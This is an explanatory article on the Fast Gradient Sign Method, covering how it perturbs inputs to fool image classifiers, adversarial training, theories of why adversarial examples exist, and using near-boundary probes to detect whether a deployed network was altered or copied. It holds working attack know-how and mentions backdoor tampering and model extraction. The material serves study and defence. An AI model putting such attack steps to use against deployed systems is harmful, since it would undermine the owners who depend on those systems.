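# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and its use in comparing two neural networks near their decision boundaries

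## What is a decision boundary, and when do two networks differ?

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) alters an input to a neural network so that the network is likely to mislabel it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and used it to fool image classifiers and to train more resistant ones. It moves every pixel of an image by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the network's error on that image. FGSM also helps in comparing two networks. Two classifiers can have almost the same accuracy on a test set and still label particular images differently, and FGSM needs little computation to make images close to the point where a network switches from one label to another. Le Merrer and Trédan used it this way in *TamperNN* (2019) to detect whether somebody had altered a network after its release.

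### From pixels to a loss

A classifier is a function that takes an input vector $x$ of $n$ numbers and returns a score for each of $K$ classes. The class with the highest score is the label. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, $n$ is 784 (28 by 28 pixels) and $K$ is 10. A neural network computes the scores in layers. The layers between the input and the scores are called hidden layers. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. Training sets the weights and biases, written together as $\theta$.

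The scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ can be any numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that one can read them as probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the label stays the same. The loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on input $x$ when the correct class is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which is close to zero when the correct class's probability $p_y$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches 0.

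A gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each of a set of numbers increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, which it adjusts to lower the loss while the image stays fixed. FGSM instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J$, to decide how to change the pixels. This gradient has one component per pixel. Backpropagation, the layer-by-layer use of the chain rule that training also relies on, computes it efficiently.

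A toy classifier makes this concrete. Take images of three pixels and two classes, A and B, with no hidden layer, and let the scores be

$$z_A = 2x_1 - x_2, \qquad z_B = x_2 + x_3.$$

The input (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) gets scores of 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B, so its label is A. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40. If A is correct, the loss is about 0.51 and the input gradient is 0.40 × (−2, 2, 1), or roughly (−0.80, 0.80, 0.40). Lowering the first pixel or raising either of the others therefore increases the loss. The weight gradient has six components, three for each score, and doesn't show which pixel to change.

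### The size of a change

Whether a change counts as small depends on how it is measured. Suppose the change to the three pixels is $r$ = (−0.1, 0.2, 0.2). Its max norm, written $\|r\|_\infty$, is the largest absolute value of any component, here 0.2. Its Euclidean norm, written $\|r\|_2$, is its ordinary length, $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04}$, here 0.3. Some attacks instead limit the number of components they change, here 3. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) covers all three measures, under the names $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_0$.

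The max norm and the Euclidean norm of a change are similar for an image with three pixels, but they can differ greatly for one with 784. Changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives a max norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 2.8, because the Euclidean norm adds up contributions from all the pixels, while the max norm depends only on the largest change to any one pixel. FGSM uses the max norm.

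Adding $r$ to the toy input gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), with scores of 0.6 for A and 1.0 for B, so the label flips to B. Adding half of $r$ gives (0.55, 0.3, 0.5), where both scores are 0.8.

### The boundary and the margin

That halfway input lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores are equal. Le Merrer and Trédan define it as the inputs where at least two classes tie for the highest probability, which is equivalent because softmax preserves the order of the scores. If a digit classifier gives equal scores to 3 and 8 but a higher one to 7, the tie between 3 and 8 does not put the image on the boundary. In the toy classifier the boundary is a flat plane, $2x_1 - 2x_2 - x_3 = 0$. In a deep network it is generally a bent surface with no short formula, but anyone who can see the scores can check whether a given input lies on it.

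The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class, whether or not the prediction is correct. It is 0.4 for the original toy input and zero on the boundary. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, do the same subtraction with probabilities and call the result the prediction confidence. They note that it differs from the standard multi-class margin of learning theory, which uses the true label.

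A margin also depends on the scale of the scores, so it does not measure distance to the boundary. Doubling every weight in the toy classifier doubles its scores, and the margin of the original input goes from 0.4 to 0.8, but the boundary stays where it was and no input changes its label. A small margin suggests that the boundary is near, but it is a poor basis for comparing two networks unless their scores run on similar scales.

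An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which first reported such inputs for deep networks. For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the change $r$ with the smallest Euclidean norm that made the network give $x + r$ that label while every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, by minimising a weighted combination of the size of $r$ and the loss for the chosen label. On AlexNet, a classifier of photographs, they produced barely visible changes that turned correctly recognised pictures into "ostrich". On MNIST, they also tested random noise. One network with two hidden layers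 of 100 units made no errors on its training images. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square) made it misclassify every one of them, while larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors, which shows that the errors came from the direction of the change rather than its size.

### When two networks differ

Whether an input is an adversarial example depends on its correct label. Comparing two networks doesn't require a correct label, because all that matters is whether both networks give the input the same label. Le Merrer and Trédan define two networks as distinguishable through their labels if and only if they label at least one input differently. That input may be a photograph, a digit or a meaningless pattern of pixels.

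Nobody can try every input, so in practice people pick a finite set $S$ and count. The disagreement rate of networks $M$ and $M'$ on $S$ is

$$\Delta(M, M', S) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ in } S \text{ with } M(x) \neq M'(x)}{\text{number of inputs in } S}.$$

The rate depends on the set of images used. The same two networks can have a rate of 0 on ordinary test images and a high rate on images chosen to expose differences. The count also assumes that both networks use the same classes, so that label 3 means the same thing in each.

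Accuracy is a bad substitute for this count. Imagine ten images and two networks that each get nine right, so both have 90% accuracy. If both make the same mistake on the same image, the disagreement rate is 0%. If they mislabel the same image in different ways, it is 10%, and if they fail on different images, it is 20%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who call the disagreement rate on a test set churn, show that it is at most the sum of the two error rates, and that for two networks of equal accuracy it can be anything from zero to that sum if there are enough classes and images.

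Real networks fall well inside this range. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same architecture ten times on each of several image collections, varying only the random elements of training:

| Image collection | Average accuracy | Disagreement rate | Ceiling from the error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 93.97% | 5.72% | about 12% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 76% | 15.22% | 48% |

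Two ImageNet networks with similar accuracy give different labels to about one test image in seven. Disagreement is much more common on images that a network misclassifies. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 2.62% among correctly classified images and 53.82% among misclassified ones.

Two networks can have the same accuracy and still classify some images differently. Le Merrer and Trédan set the smallest weights of a digit classifier to zero, and its accuracy on the MNIST test set stayed at 0.9849. They counted the original and modified versions as indistinguishable on that set, but equal accuracy alone does not prove this, because one newly correct image and one newly wrong one would cancel out.

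### Different weights, same function

Someone who has both sets of weights can compare them directly instead of comparing the networks' labels. If every weight matches, the two networks compute the same function, apart from tiny differences between computers. Different weights don't show that the functions differ, because many settings of the weights produce exactly the same function.

The simplest case is a change in the order of the hidden units. Write $w_j$ and $b_j$ for the incoming weights and bias of hidden unit $j$, $a_j$ for its outgoing weights, and $\sigma$ for the activation. A layer of $N$ such units contributes

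$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j)$$

to what comes next. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) spells out the consequence: if each unit keeps its own weights and bias, shuffling the units only reorders the terms of a sum, and the total is the same for every input. The number of available shuffles is enormous. A layer of $N$ units has $N!$ orderings, and the orderings of different layers multiply. The MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units therefore has more than $10^{315}$ arrangements of its weights that all compute one function. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) credits this count to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 and to Chen and colleagues in 1993.

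Rescaling also gives a continuous family of weight settings that compute the same function. The common ReLU activation returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the input doubles the output. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's function unchanged, and the same works for any other positive factor. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that rescaling fails for S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid and tanh, while reordering units works for any activation.

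Two networks that compute the same function return the same scores for every input. Agreeing on every label is a weaker condition, because networks with different scores can still assign the same labels. For example, doubling the toy classifier's weights changes its scores but not its labels, so an observer who sees only labels cannot distinguish the new classifier from the original.

### Why people compare networks, and what they can see

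People commonly compare two networks when one may be an altered copy of the other. For example, a company may put a network on a device or behind a web service and later want to know whether it is still the network it released. Someone may have compressed it to save memory, fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data), or tampered with it, for instance by planting a hidden response to a special pattern. To check, the company looks for any input whose label has changed.

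An owner who suspects that another network is a stolen copy looks for evidence that the two networks agree on inputs where an independent network would probably have given another label. A thief may take the weights outright, or may send the original network many queries and use the answers to build an imitation, a form of what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), calls model extraction.

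People also compare networks that they trained separately, for example before replacing an old version with a new one. Such networks normally disagree on some inputs, even when the training recipe is identical. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues fixed the starting weights and the order of the training data for a CIFAR-10 network, the disagreement rate fell to zero on CPUs but was still 3.7% on GPUs, whose calculations do not repeat exactly from run to run.

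How two networks can be compared depends on the access available. White-box access allows someone to read a network's weights and compute its gradients, while black-box access allows them only to send inputs and see outputs. NIST's white-box attacker also knows the training data, and NIST recognises a range of "gray-box" cases in between. Some black-box services return a probability for each class, and others return only the label. Le Merrer and Trédan assume that only the label is returned, which makes the problem harder and the method more widely usable. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues observe in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) that many measures that compare outputs need only black-box access, while those that use gradients need white-box access.

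Someone with white-box access to both networks can check the weights directly, for instance by comparing hashes (short codes computed from the stored numbers). This catches any alteration, but it also flags a harmless reordering of hidden units.

Comparing two networks with FGSM requires white-box access to only one of them. The reference network supplies the gradients for making the test inputs, and the compared network only has to label them. An owner checking a deployed copy usually has the original's weights but gets only labels from the device.

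## How does the Fast Gradient Sign Method change an input?

FGSM solves a small optimisation problem. Take an input $x$ with correct class $y$, and let no pixel move by more than a chosen step size $\varepsilon$. The problem is to find the change $\eta$ that raises the loss $J(\theta, x + \eta, y)$ the most. An exact answer is usually out of reach for a deep network, because the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with its first-order approximation, a straight-line estimate based on the gradient at $x$:

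$$J(\theta, x + \eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + g \cdot \eta, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y).$$

The first term does not depend on $\eta$, so only the dot product $g \cdot \eta = \sum_i g_i \eta_i$ matters. Each pixel contributes its own term to this sum, and the limit applies to each pixel separately, so one can pick the best value for every pixel without looking at the rest. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $+\varepsilon$. If it is negative, the best choice is $-\varepsilon$. Either way the pixel adds $\varepsilon |g_i|$ to the loss. The solution is

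$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{with a predicted rise in loss of } \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

Every pixel with a nonzero gradient therefore moves equally far, however little it affects the loss.

In the three-pixel toy classifier, the input (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) has a loss of 0.51 and a gradient of (−0.80, 0.80, 0.40). With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, FGSM lowers the first pixel by 0.1 and raises the other two by 0.1, giving (0.5, 0.3, 0.5). The predicted rise in loss is 0.1 × (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.40) = 0.20. The actual rise is 0.23, because the loss curves upwards. The new scores are 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B, so the label changes from A to B. Any step size above 0.08 changes the label, because the margin starts at 0.4 and shrinks by five times the step size.

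### The algorithm

1. Run the network on $x$ and compute the loss for the label $y$.
2. Backpropagate the loss to the input to get $g$, leaving the weights alone.
3. Replace each component of $g$ with its sign: +1, −1, or 0 where the gradient is exactly zero.
4. Multiply the signs by $\varepsilon$ and add them to $x$.
5. Clip the result to the valid range: set any pixel below 0 to 0 and any pixel above 1 to 1.
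6. Run the network on the new image and read its label.

Making the altered image takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and checking it takes one more forward pass. The L-BFGS search that Szegedy and colleagues used repeats such passes many times for each image.

Inkawhich (2018) implements these steps in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library. The code also includes a step that the formula leaves out, which is to clip the result so that every pixel stays between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A black pixel therefore does not change when the sign of its gradient is negative. Most of an MNIST image is black background, so the actual change is smaller than the formula suggests.

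The size of a step also depends on the scale of the pixel values. Many networks take normalised pixels as input. For the MNIST network, Inkawhich subtracts 0.1307 from every pixel and divides the result by 0.3081, so a step of 0.1 in ordinary pixel values is a step of about 0.32 in the network's input. Inkawhich converts the image back to ordinary pixel values before taking the step and normalises it again afterwards. The gradient's signs need no conversion, because dividing by a positive number does not change them. Step sizes from different experiments are comparable only if they use the same pixel scale.

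The user must also choose the label $y$. Inkawhich uses the correct label and skips images that the network already misclassifies. Someone comparing two networks may not have correct labels, and can instead use the label the reference network predicts. The step then pushes the image away from that label.

### Targeted and Euclidean versions

Ordinary FGSM moves away from one label without choosing where to go. A targeted version aims for a chosen class $t$, by lowering the loss for $t$:

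$$x' = x - \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)).$$

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) instead adds $\varepsilon$ times the sign of the gradient of a score that measures support for $t$, such as the raw class score. The two forms can give different images. In the toy classifier with target B and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, lowering the loss for B changes all three pixels and flips the label. Raising the score of B leaves the first pixel unchanged, because $z_B = x_2 + x_3$ does not depend on it, and the label stays A, with a score of 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B.

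A targeted step can start from random noise instead of a real image. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, taking one step from noise along the gradient of a chosen class's probability. The network assigned the resulting image to the chosen class 75.3% of the time, averaged over the ten classes. The rate was 100% for frogs and trucks but 24.7% for airplanes.

Limiting the Euclidean norm of the change instead of the max norm gives a step along the gradient itself:

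$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{with a predicted rise in loss of } \varepsilon \|g\|_2.$$

Pixels with a large gradient now move further than pixels with a small one. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) give the general rule in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. If the $\ell_p$ norm of the change is limited to $\varepsilon$, the predicted rise is $\varepsilon \|g\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The max norm ($p = \infty$) pairs with the sum of absolute values ($q = 1$), and the Euclidean norm pairs with itself.

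Goodfellow and colleagues justified the max norm by the precision of digital images. An image with 8 bits per pixel cannot record a difference smaller than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to one. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call this choice reasonable but arbitrary. They prefer the Euclidean norm because the max norm assigns the same size to a change in one corner pixel and to the same change across the whole picture, even though people can easily tell the two apart.

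### Why many small changes add up

Suppose a linear score $w \cdot x$ is computed over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. If each pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a single pixel can change the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. But if every pixel changes by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the 784 contributions add up, and the score rises by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92.

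If every pixel instead moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the contributions are the same size, but about half are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The expected change is zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{784}$ × 0.005 = 0.14. The aligned change is $\sqrt{784}$ = 28 times this standard deviation, even though each pixel moves by the same amount in both cases.

The same ratio is only 1.7 for three pixels, but it is 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which contains 150,528 numbers. This explains why the random noise that Szegedy and colleagues tried on MNIST caused no errors.

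The size of the effect, as opposed to its ratio to noise, depends on how the weights change as the images get larger. Goodfellow and colleagues held the typical weight fixed, so the effect grew in proportion to the number of pixels, $n$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this, because people normally start training with weights whose typical size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, to keep the numbers inside the network at a steady scale. The effect of an aligned step then grows like $n/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}$. They proved this for most common architectures before training, and found in experiments that the growth persisted after training.

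### When the method is exact

For logistic regression, a classifier with two classes and no hidden layer, FGSM finds the true worst change and not just an approximation. If the classes are $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)}\right).$$

This loss is curved, but it depends on the image only through $y(w \cdot x + b)$ and rises whenever that quantity falls. For any $\varepsilon$, the change that lowers the quantity most is $-\varepsilon y \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$, which is the change FGSM makes. The straight-line estimate of how much the loss rises may be wrong, as it was in the toy example, but it still gives the right direction in which to change the image.

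With three or more classes, this guarantee fails even for a network with no hidden layer. The gradient is then a sum of the classes' weight vectors, with coefficients that depend on the current probabilities, and these change as the image changes.

A ReLU network is linear only while the same hidden units stay active. A step across the input space switches some units on and others off, and each switch changes the gradient. FGSM uses the gradient at the starting point for the whole step, so it can miss a better direction further along. Iterative attacks take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

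Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that higher-order terms could dominate for steps of a realistic size, but their experiments suggest that the first-order term usually does. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST image along its FGSM direction by varying $\varepsilon$ and tracked its ten class scores. The scores changed in long, nearly straight segments, and the network kept giving wrong labels over a wide range of step sizes.

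### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on networks that are now far out of date, including a maxout network and a softmax classifier. The maxout network, one of the better image classifiers of its time, uses hidden units that each output the largest of several weighted sums. The softmax classifier has no hidden layer.

| Network | Images | $\varepsilon$ | Error on FGSM images | Average confidence |
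|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A step of 0.25 on MNIST is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the change is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this step size by arguing that the pixels are close to binary, ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. The CIFAR-10 step is on a different scale because preprocessing left the pixels with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

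The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a picture of a panda, which GoogLeNet, a network for photographs, labelled correctly. The method then changed each of the picture's input values by $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers. GoogLeNet labelled the changed picture a gibbon, although the two pictures look identical.

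Inkawhich's tutorial shows that errors increase with step size. A small convolutional network correctly classified 98.7% of unchanged MNIST test images, 96.3% at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, 90.6% at 0.1, 55.8% at 0.2 and 32.5% at 0.25. How vulnerable a network looks therefore depends heavily on the step size. At the same step size of 0.25, this network made fewer errors (67.5%) than the 2014 maxout network.

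### Adversarial training

A cheap way of making adversarial examples also made it practical to train on them in bulk. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the training objective to an equal mixture of the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} J\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big).$$

Adversarial training generates new FGSM images throughout training, so that the images always target the current version of the network. It cut the maxout network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still high, at 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect, with error rates on FGSM images of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary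 digits, reducing an enlarged maxout network's error on the normal test set from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%.

By the first-order approximation, the loss on the FGSM image is roughly $J + \varepsilon \|g\|_1$, so the new objective, an equal mixture of the clean and FGSM losses, is roughly $J + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\|g\|_1$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that adversarial training with FGSM amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on large input gradients, and their experiments supported this.

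The 17.9% figure measures resistance to FGSM, which is a weaker property than resistance to adversarial examples in general. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that early adversarial training appeared strong because of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop giving an attacker useful directions although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Other attacks can get around this masking. A reference network with masked gradients would also be a poor source of test inputs for comparing networks.

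### Does linearity cause adversarial examples?

Goodfellow and colleagues presented FGSM both as a tool and as evidence for their explanation of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets, too rare to turn up in a test set but scattered so densely that every image has one nearby, much as every real number has a rational number close to it. Szegedy and colleagues thought the strong nonlinearity of deep networks made this possible.

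Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear. Designers favour units such as ReLU and maxout because nearly linear networks are easier to train, but a linear function of many pixels adds up tiny changes, as in the 784-pixel example. If this explanation is right, adversarial examples should fill broad regions, because any large enough step roughly along the gradient will reach one. The long stretches of wrong labels along the FGSM direction fit this explanation better than the idea of tiny pockets. The behaviour of radial basis function networks also fits it better. These networks are far from linear because their units respond only near a stored pattern. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ gave one such network an error rate of 55.4% on MNIST, but its average confidence in the wrong labels was just 1.2%.

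Tanay and Griffin objected to the central step of the argument. If weights and pixels keep the same typical values as images get larger, both the score and the change in the score grow in proportion to the number of pixels, so the ratio between them stays the same. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, they needed changes with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both are about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier was hardly any easier to fool with fifty times as many pixels.

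Strong regularisation (penalties during training that keep a network's response to its input small) may explain why this seems to contradict the $\sqrt{n}$ growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found. They also found that such regularisation weakens the growth and eventually removes it, and Tanay and Griffin mention that they could have reached better error rates with less regularisation.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Their images have 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An image reaches the boundary only when its whole right half is turned grey, and a person would also call that image a borderline case. The problem is artificial, as they admit, but it shows that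 linearity and thousands of pixels are not enough on their own to produce adversarial examples.

Their own explanation is that real images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary can separate the two classes on that sheet and still be tilted so that it lies close to the sheet. The tilt barely reduces test accuracy, because the test images all lie on the sheet, but a small step off the sheet crosses the boundary. In their experiments with linear classifiers, stronger regularisation reduced the tilt.

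More recent measurements support part of the linear account and complicate the rest. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest boundary point to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then repeated the search in up to 50 directions, each at right angles to the earlier ones. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary generally stayed close in the directions between them. For an ordinarily trained network, the image changes needed to reach the boundary were still hard to see after 50 directions. These results are good evidence that adversarial examples do not lie in isolated pockets.

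They also found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter and more distant. If too much linearity were the only reason networks are vulnerable, resistant networks should have more sharply curved boundaries. The first-order formula offers a possible explanation, since the damage it predicts depends on the size of the gradient, and a network can have both a flat boundary and a small gradient.

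Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that the linear account does not easily explain why iterative attacks work better than FGSM, which suggests that local nonlinearity matters. This is a fair argument against pure linearity, though further steps could also improve somewhat on the first in a roughly linear network.

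They propose a different cause: the inputs that a network confidently assigns to each class nearly fill the space of possible inputs, which would put every image close to every class. To test this, they estimated in how many independent directions the inputs assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence vary. CIFAR-10 images consist of 3,072 numbers. By their estimates, real images of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20 directions, while the inputs that a standard network assigns to one class with that confidence vary in about 3,060. Across 18 networks, this number was lower for the more resistant ones, down to about 250.

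Part of that correlation may come from how dimension is measured. Salvatore and colleagues sample each set by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network is confident. If a tiny adjustment is enough, the samples will be almost as varied as the noise, so an easily fooled network will tend to have a high measured dimension whatever the cause.

Other explanations involve superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. An attacker can then change one feature by slightly changing many others that overlap with it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that vulnerability to attack more than tripled in small artificial networks as superposition formed, but is cautious about extending this result to practical networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025)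 develops the same idea using toy models and public datasets.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, they found that changing superposition changed resistance to these examples, and that changing resistance changed superposition. In ResNet18, a practical image classifier, they tested only whether adversarial training changes superposition, and found that it does. Whether reducing superposition would make such a network more resistant remains open.

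Gorton and Lewis say that the field has reached no consensus on why adversarial examples exist, as do Salvatore and colleagues. FGSM does not depend on the explanation, because it needs only a gradient whose signs point towards higher loss for the length of the step. Running the network on the new image then shows whether the label changed. A changed label does not show which explanation is right, since a tilted boundary, a high-dimensional set of accepted inputs or overlapping features could each leave a boundary within reach of one step.

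### How people use it now

FGSM is no longer a serious test of how well a network resists attack. It is still used as a quick baseline, as a first exercise for students (PyTorch's maintainers updated Inkawhich's tutorial in January 2025), and in training, where a network may need millions of adversarial examples. Ciosek and colleagues review several fast training methods based on it. In one, from 2020, Wong and colleagues added a random starting point to FGSM and, with suitable settings, matched training that uses an iterative attack requiring more computation.

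Ciosek and colleagues remove the backward pass by fitting a linear regression that predicts the input gradient from the values in a hidden layer. They then take the usual sign step. In one test on a language model, this raised successful attacks per second by 532% but lowered the share of attempts that succeeded from 12.6% to 6.8%.

Such savings matter little for small image classifiers. Inkawhich's script makes about 69,000 FGSM images, one at a time, in just over two and a half minutes on a graphics processor.

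## Why test two networks near their decision boundaries?

A small alteration to a network can change the label it gives an input only if the input's margin is already small. A probe is an input chosen to reveal whether two networks give different labels, so an image that the reference network classifies by a wide margin is a poor probe for a small alteration. FGSM makes a probe from an ordinary image, the seed input, by pushing it towards a decision boundary, which takes little computation.

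### The margin inequality

Start with two classes, A and B. Let $f(x)$ be the reference network's score for A minus its score for B, so that the label is A when $f(x)$ is positive and B when it is negative. Let $g(x)$ be the same quantity for the compared network. If the two networks label $x$ differently, $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ lie on opposite sides of zero, so

$$|f(x) - g(x)| = |f(x)| + |g(x)| \geq |f(x)|.$$

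The labels can therefore differ at $x$ only if $|f(x)|$, the reference network's margin, is at most $|f(x) - g(x)|$.

For several classes, write $z_k$ for the reference network's scores and $z'_k$ for the compared network's, and suppose that no score at $x$ differs by more than $\delta$. If the reference network predicts class $a$ with margin $m$, then for every other class $b$

$$z'_a - z'_b \;\geq\; (z_a - \delta) - (z_b + \delta) \;\geq\; m - 2\delta.$$

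Class $a$'s score can fall by up to $\delta$ while a rival's rises by up to $\delta$, so the label can change only where the margin $m$ is at most $2\delta$.

Suppose a digit classifier gives an image a score of 5.0 for 3, 4.6 for 8 and much less for every other digit, and compressing the network changes no score by more than 0.3. The margin between the top two scores can then shrink by up to 0.6. This image has a margin of only 0.4, so its label can change, as it does if the scores become 4.7 and 4.9. An image with a margin of 2 keeps its label.

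A small margin is necessary but not sufficient for the label to change. If both scores rise by 0.3, the margin stays the same and the network still labels the image a 3. The label changes only if the boundary moves past the image.

The toy classifier from earlier, with $f(x) = 2x_1 - 2x_2 - x_3$, shows how much the direction matters. Changing the weight on the first pixel from 2 to 1.9 gives $g(x) = f(x) - 0.1x_1$. Pixels lie between 0 and 1, so $f$ and $g$ never differ by more than 0.1. The input (0.6, 0.4, 0.35) has $f = 0.05$ and $g = -0.01$, so its label changes from A to B. The input (0.6, 0.4, 0.45) is just as close to the original boundary, but it has $f = -0.05$ and $g = -0.11$, so it stays B. This change can never turn a B into an A, so comparing labels on the B side cannot detect it.

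The inequality, like the margin, is not very informative when the two networks' scores are on different scales, which can happen when they are trained separately. It is most useful for comparing a network with a lightly altered copy.

It also does not show how far the boundary moves. To first order, that distance is the change in $f$ divided by the length of the gradient of $f$. In the toy case the gradient has length 3, so a change of 0.06 moves the boundary by about 0.02. Where the gradient is smaller, the same change in $f$ moves the boundary further. Distances to the boundary also vary widely between images. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) studied a network that tells ships from planes. The nearest boundary points they found were at a Euclidean distance of 0.178 from one image and 2.14 from another.

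### How many probes does it take?

Suppose an alteration changes the label of each probe with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $s$ probes miss it with probability $(1-p)^s$, so the chance of detecting it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^s.$$

If each independent probe has probability $p$ of revealing a difference between the networks, detecting it with probability $c$ takes at least $\log(1-c)/\log(1-p)$ probes, rounded up. For 99% detection, that is 7 probes at $p = 0.5$, 44 at $p = 0.1$ and 459 at $p = 0.01$. Le Merrer and Trédan, who derived the formula for this purpose, give 6 and 458 for the first and last cases because they round down, but 6 probes at $p = 0.5$ reach only 98.4%.

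The altered toy classifier shows what a good choice of probes saves. If each of the three pixels takes a random value between 0 and 1, one can work out the exact share of inputs that change label:

| Inputs used as probes | Share that change label | Probes for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Any input | 2.3% | 200 |
| Margin at most 0.1 | 30% | 13 |
| Margin at most 0.1 and label A | 63% | 5 |

An owner cannot normally use the last row, because it requires knowing which way the boundary moved. The second row requires only the reference network's scores and a rough idea of the alteration's size.

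A check with fewer queries also uses fewer resources and is harder to notice, which matters to Le Merrer and Trédan because they want owners to be able to repeat it often. They point out that someone who tampers with a network tries to preserve its accuracy, which keeps $p$ low on ordinary test images.

One changed label proves that a network was altered, provided that the original always gives the same label to the same input. Le Merrer and Trédan assume that it does, which rules out false alarms. On real hardware, however, small differences in arithmetic could change the label of a probe that lies almost exactly on the boundary. By the margin inequality, if moving the network to another machine changes no score by more than 0.00001, the move cannot change the label of a probe with a margin above 0.00002. The best probes therefore have a margin that is small but still large enough to prevent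 such false alarms.

The independence assumption is harder to satisfy. A hundred probes made from near-identical images of a 4 probably lie beside the same stretch of boundary. If that stretch moves, most of them change label, and otherwise none do, so the hundred probes provide little more information than one.

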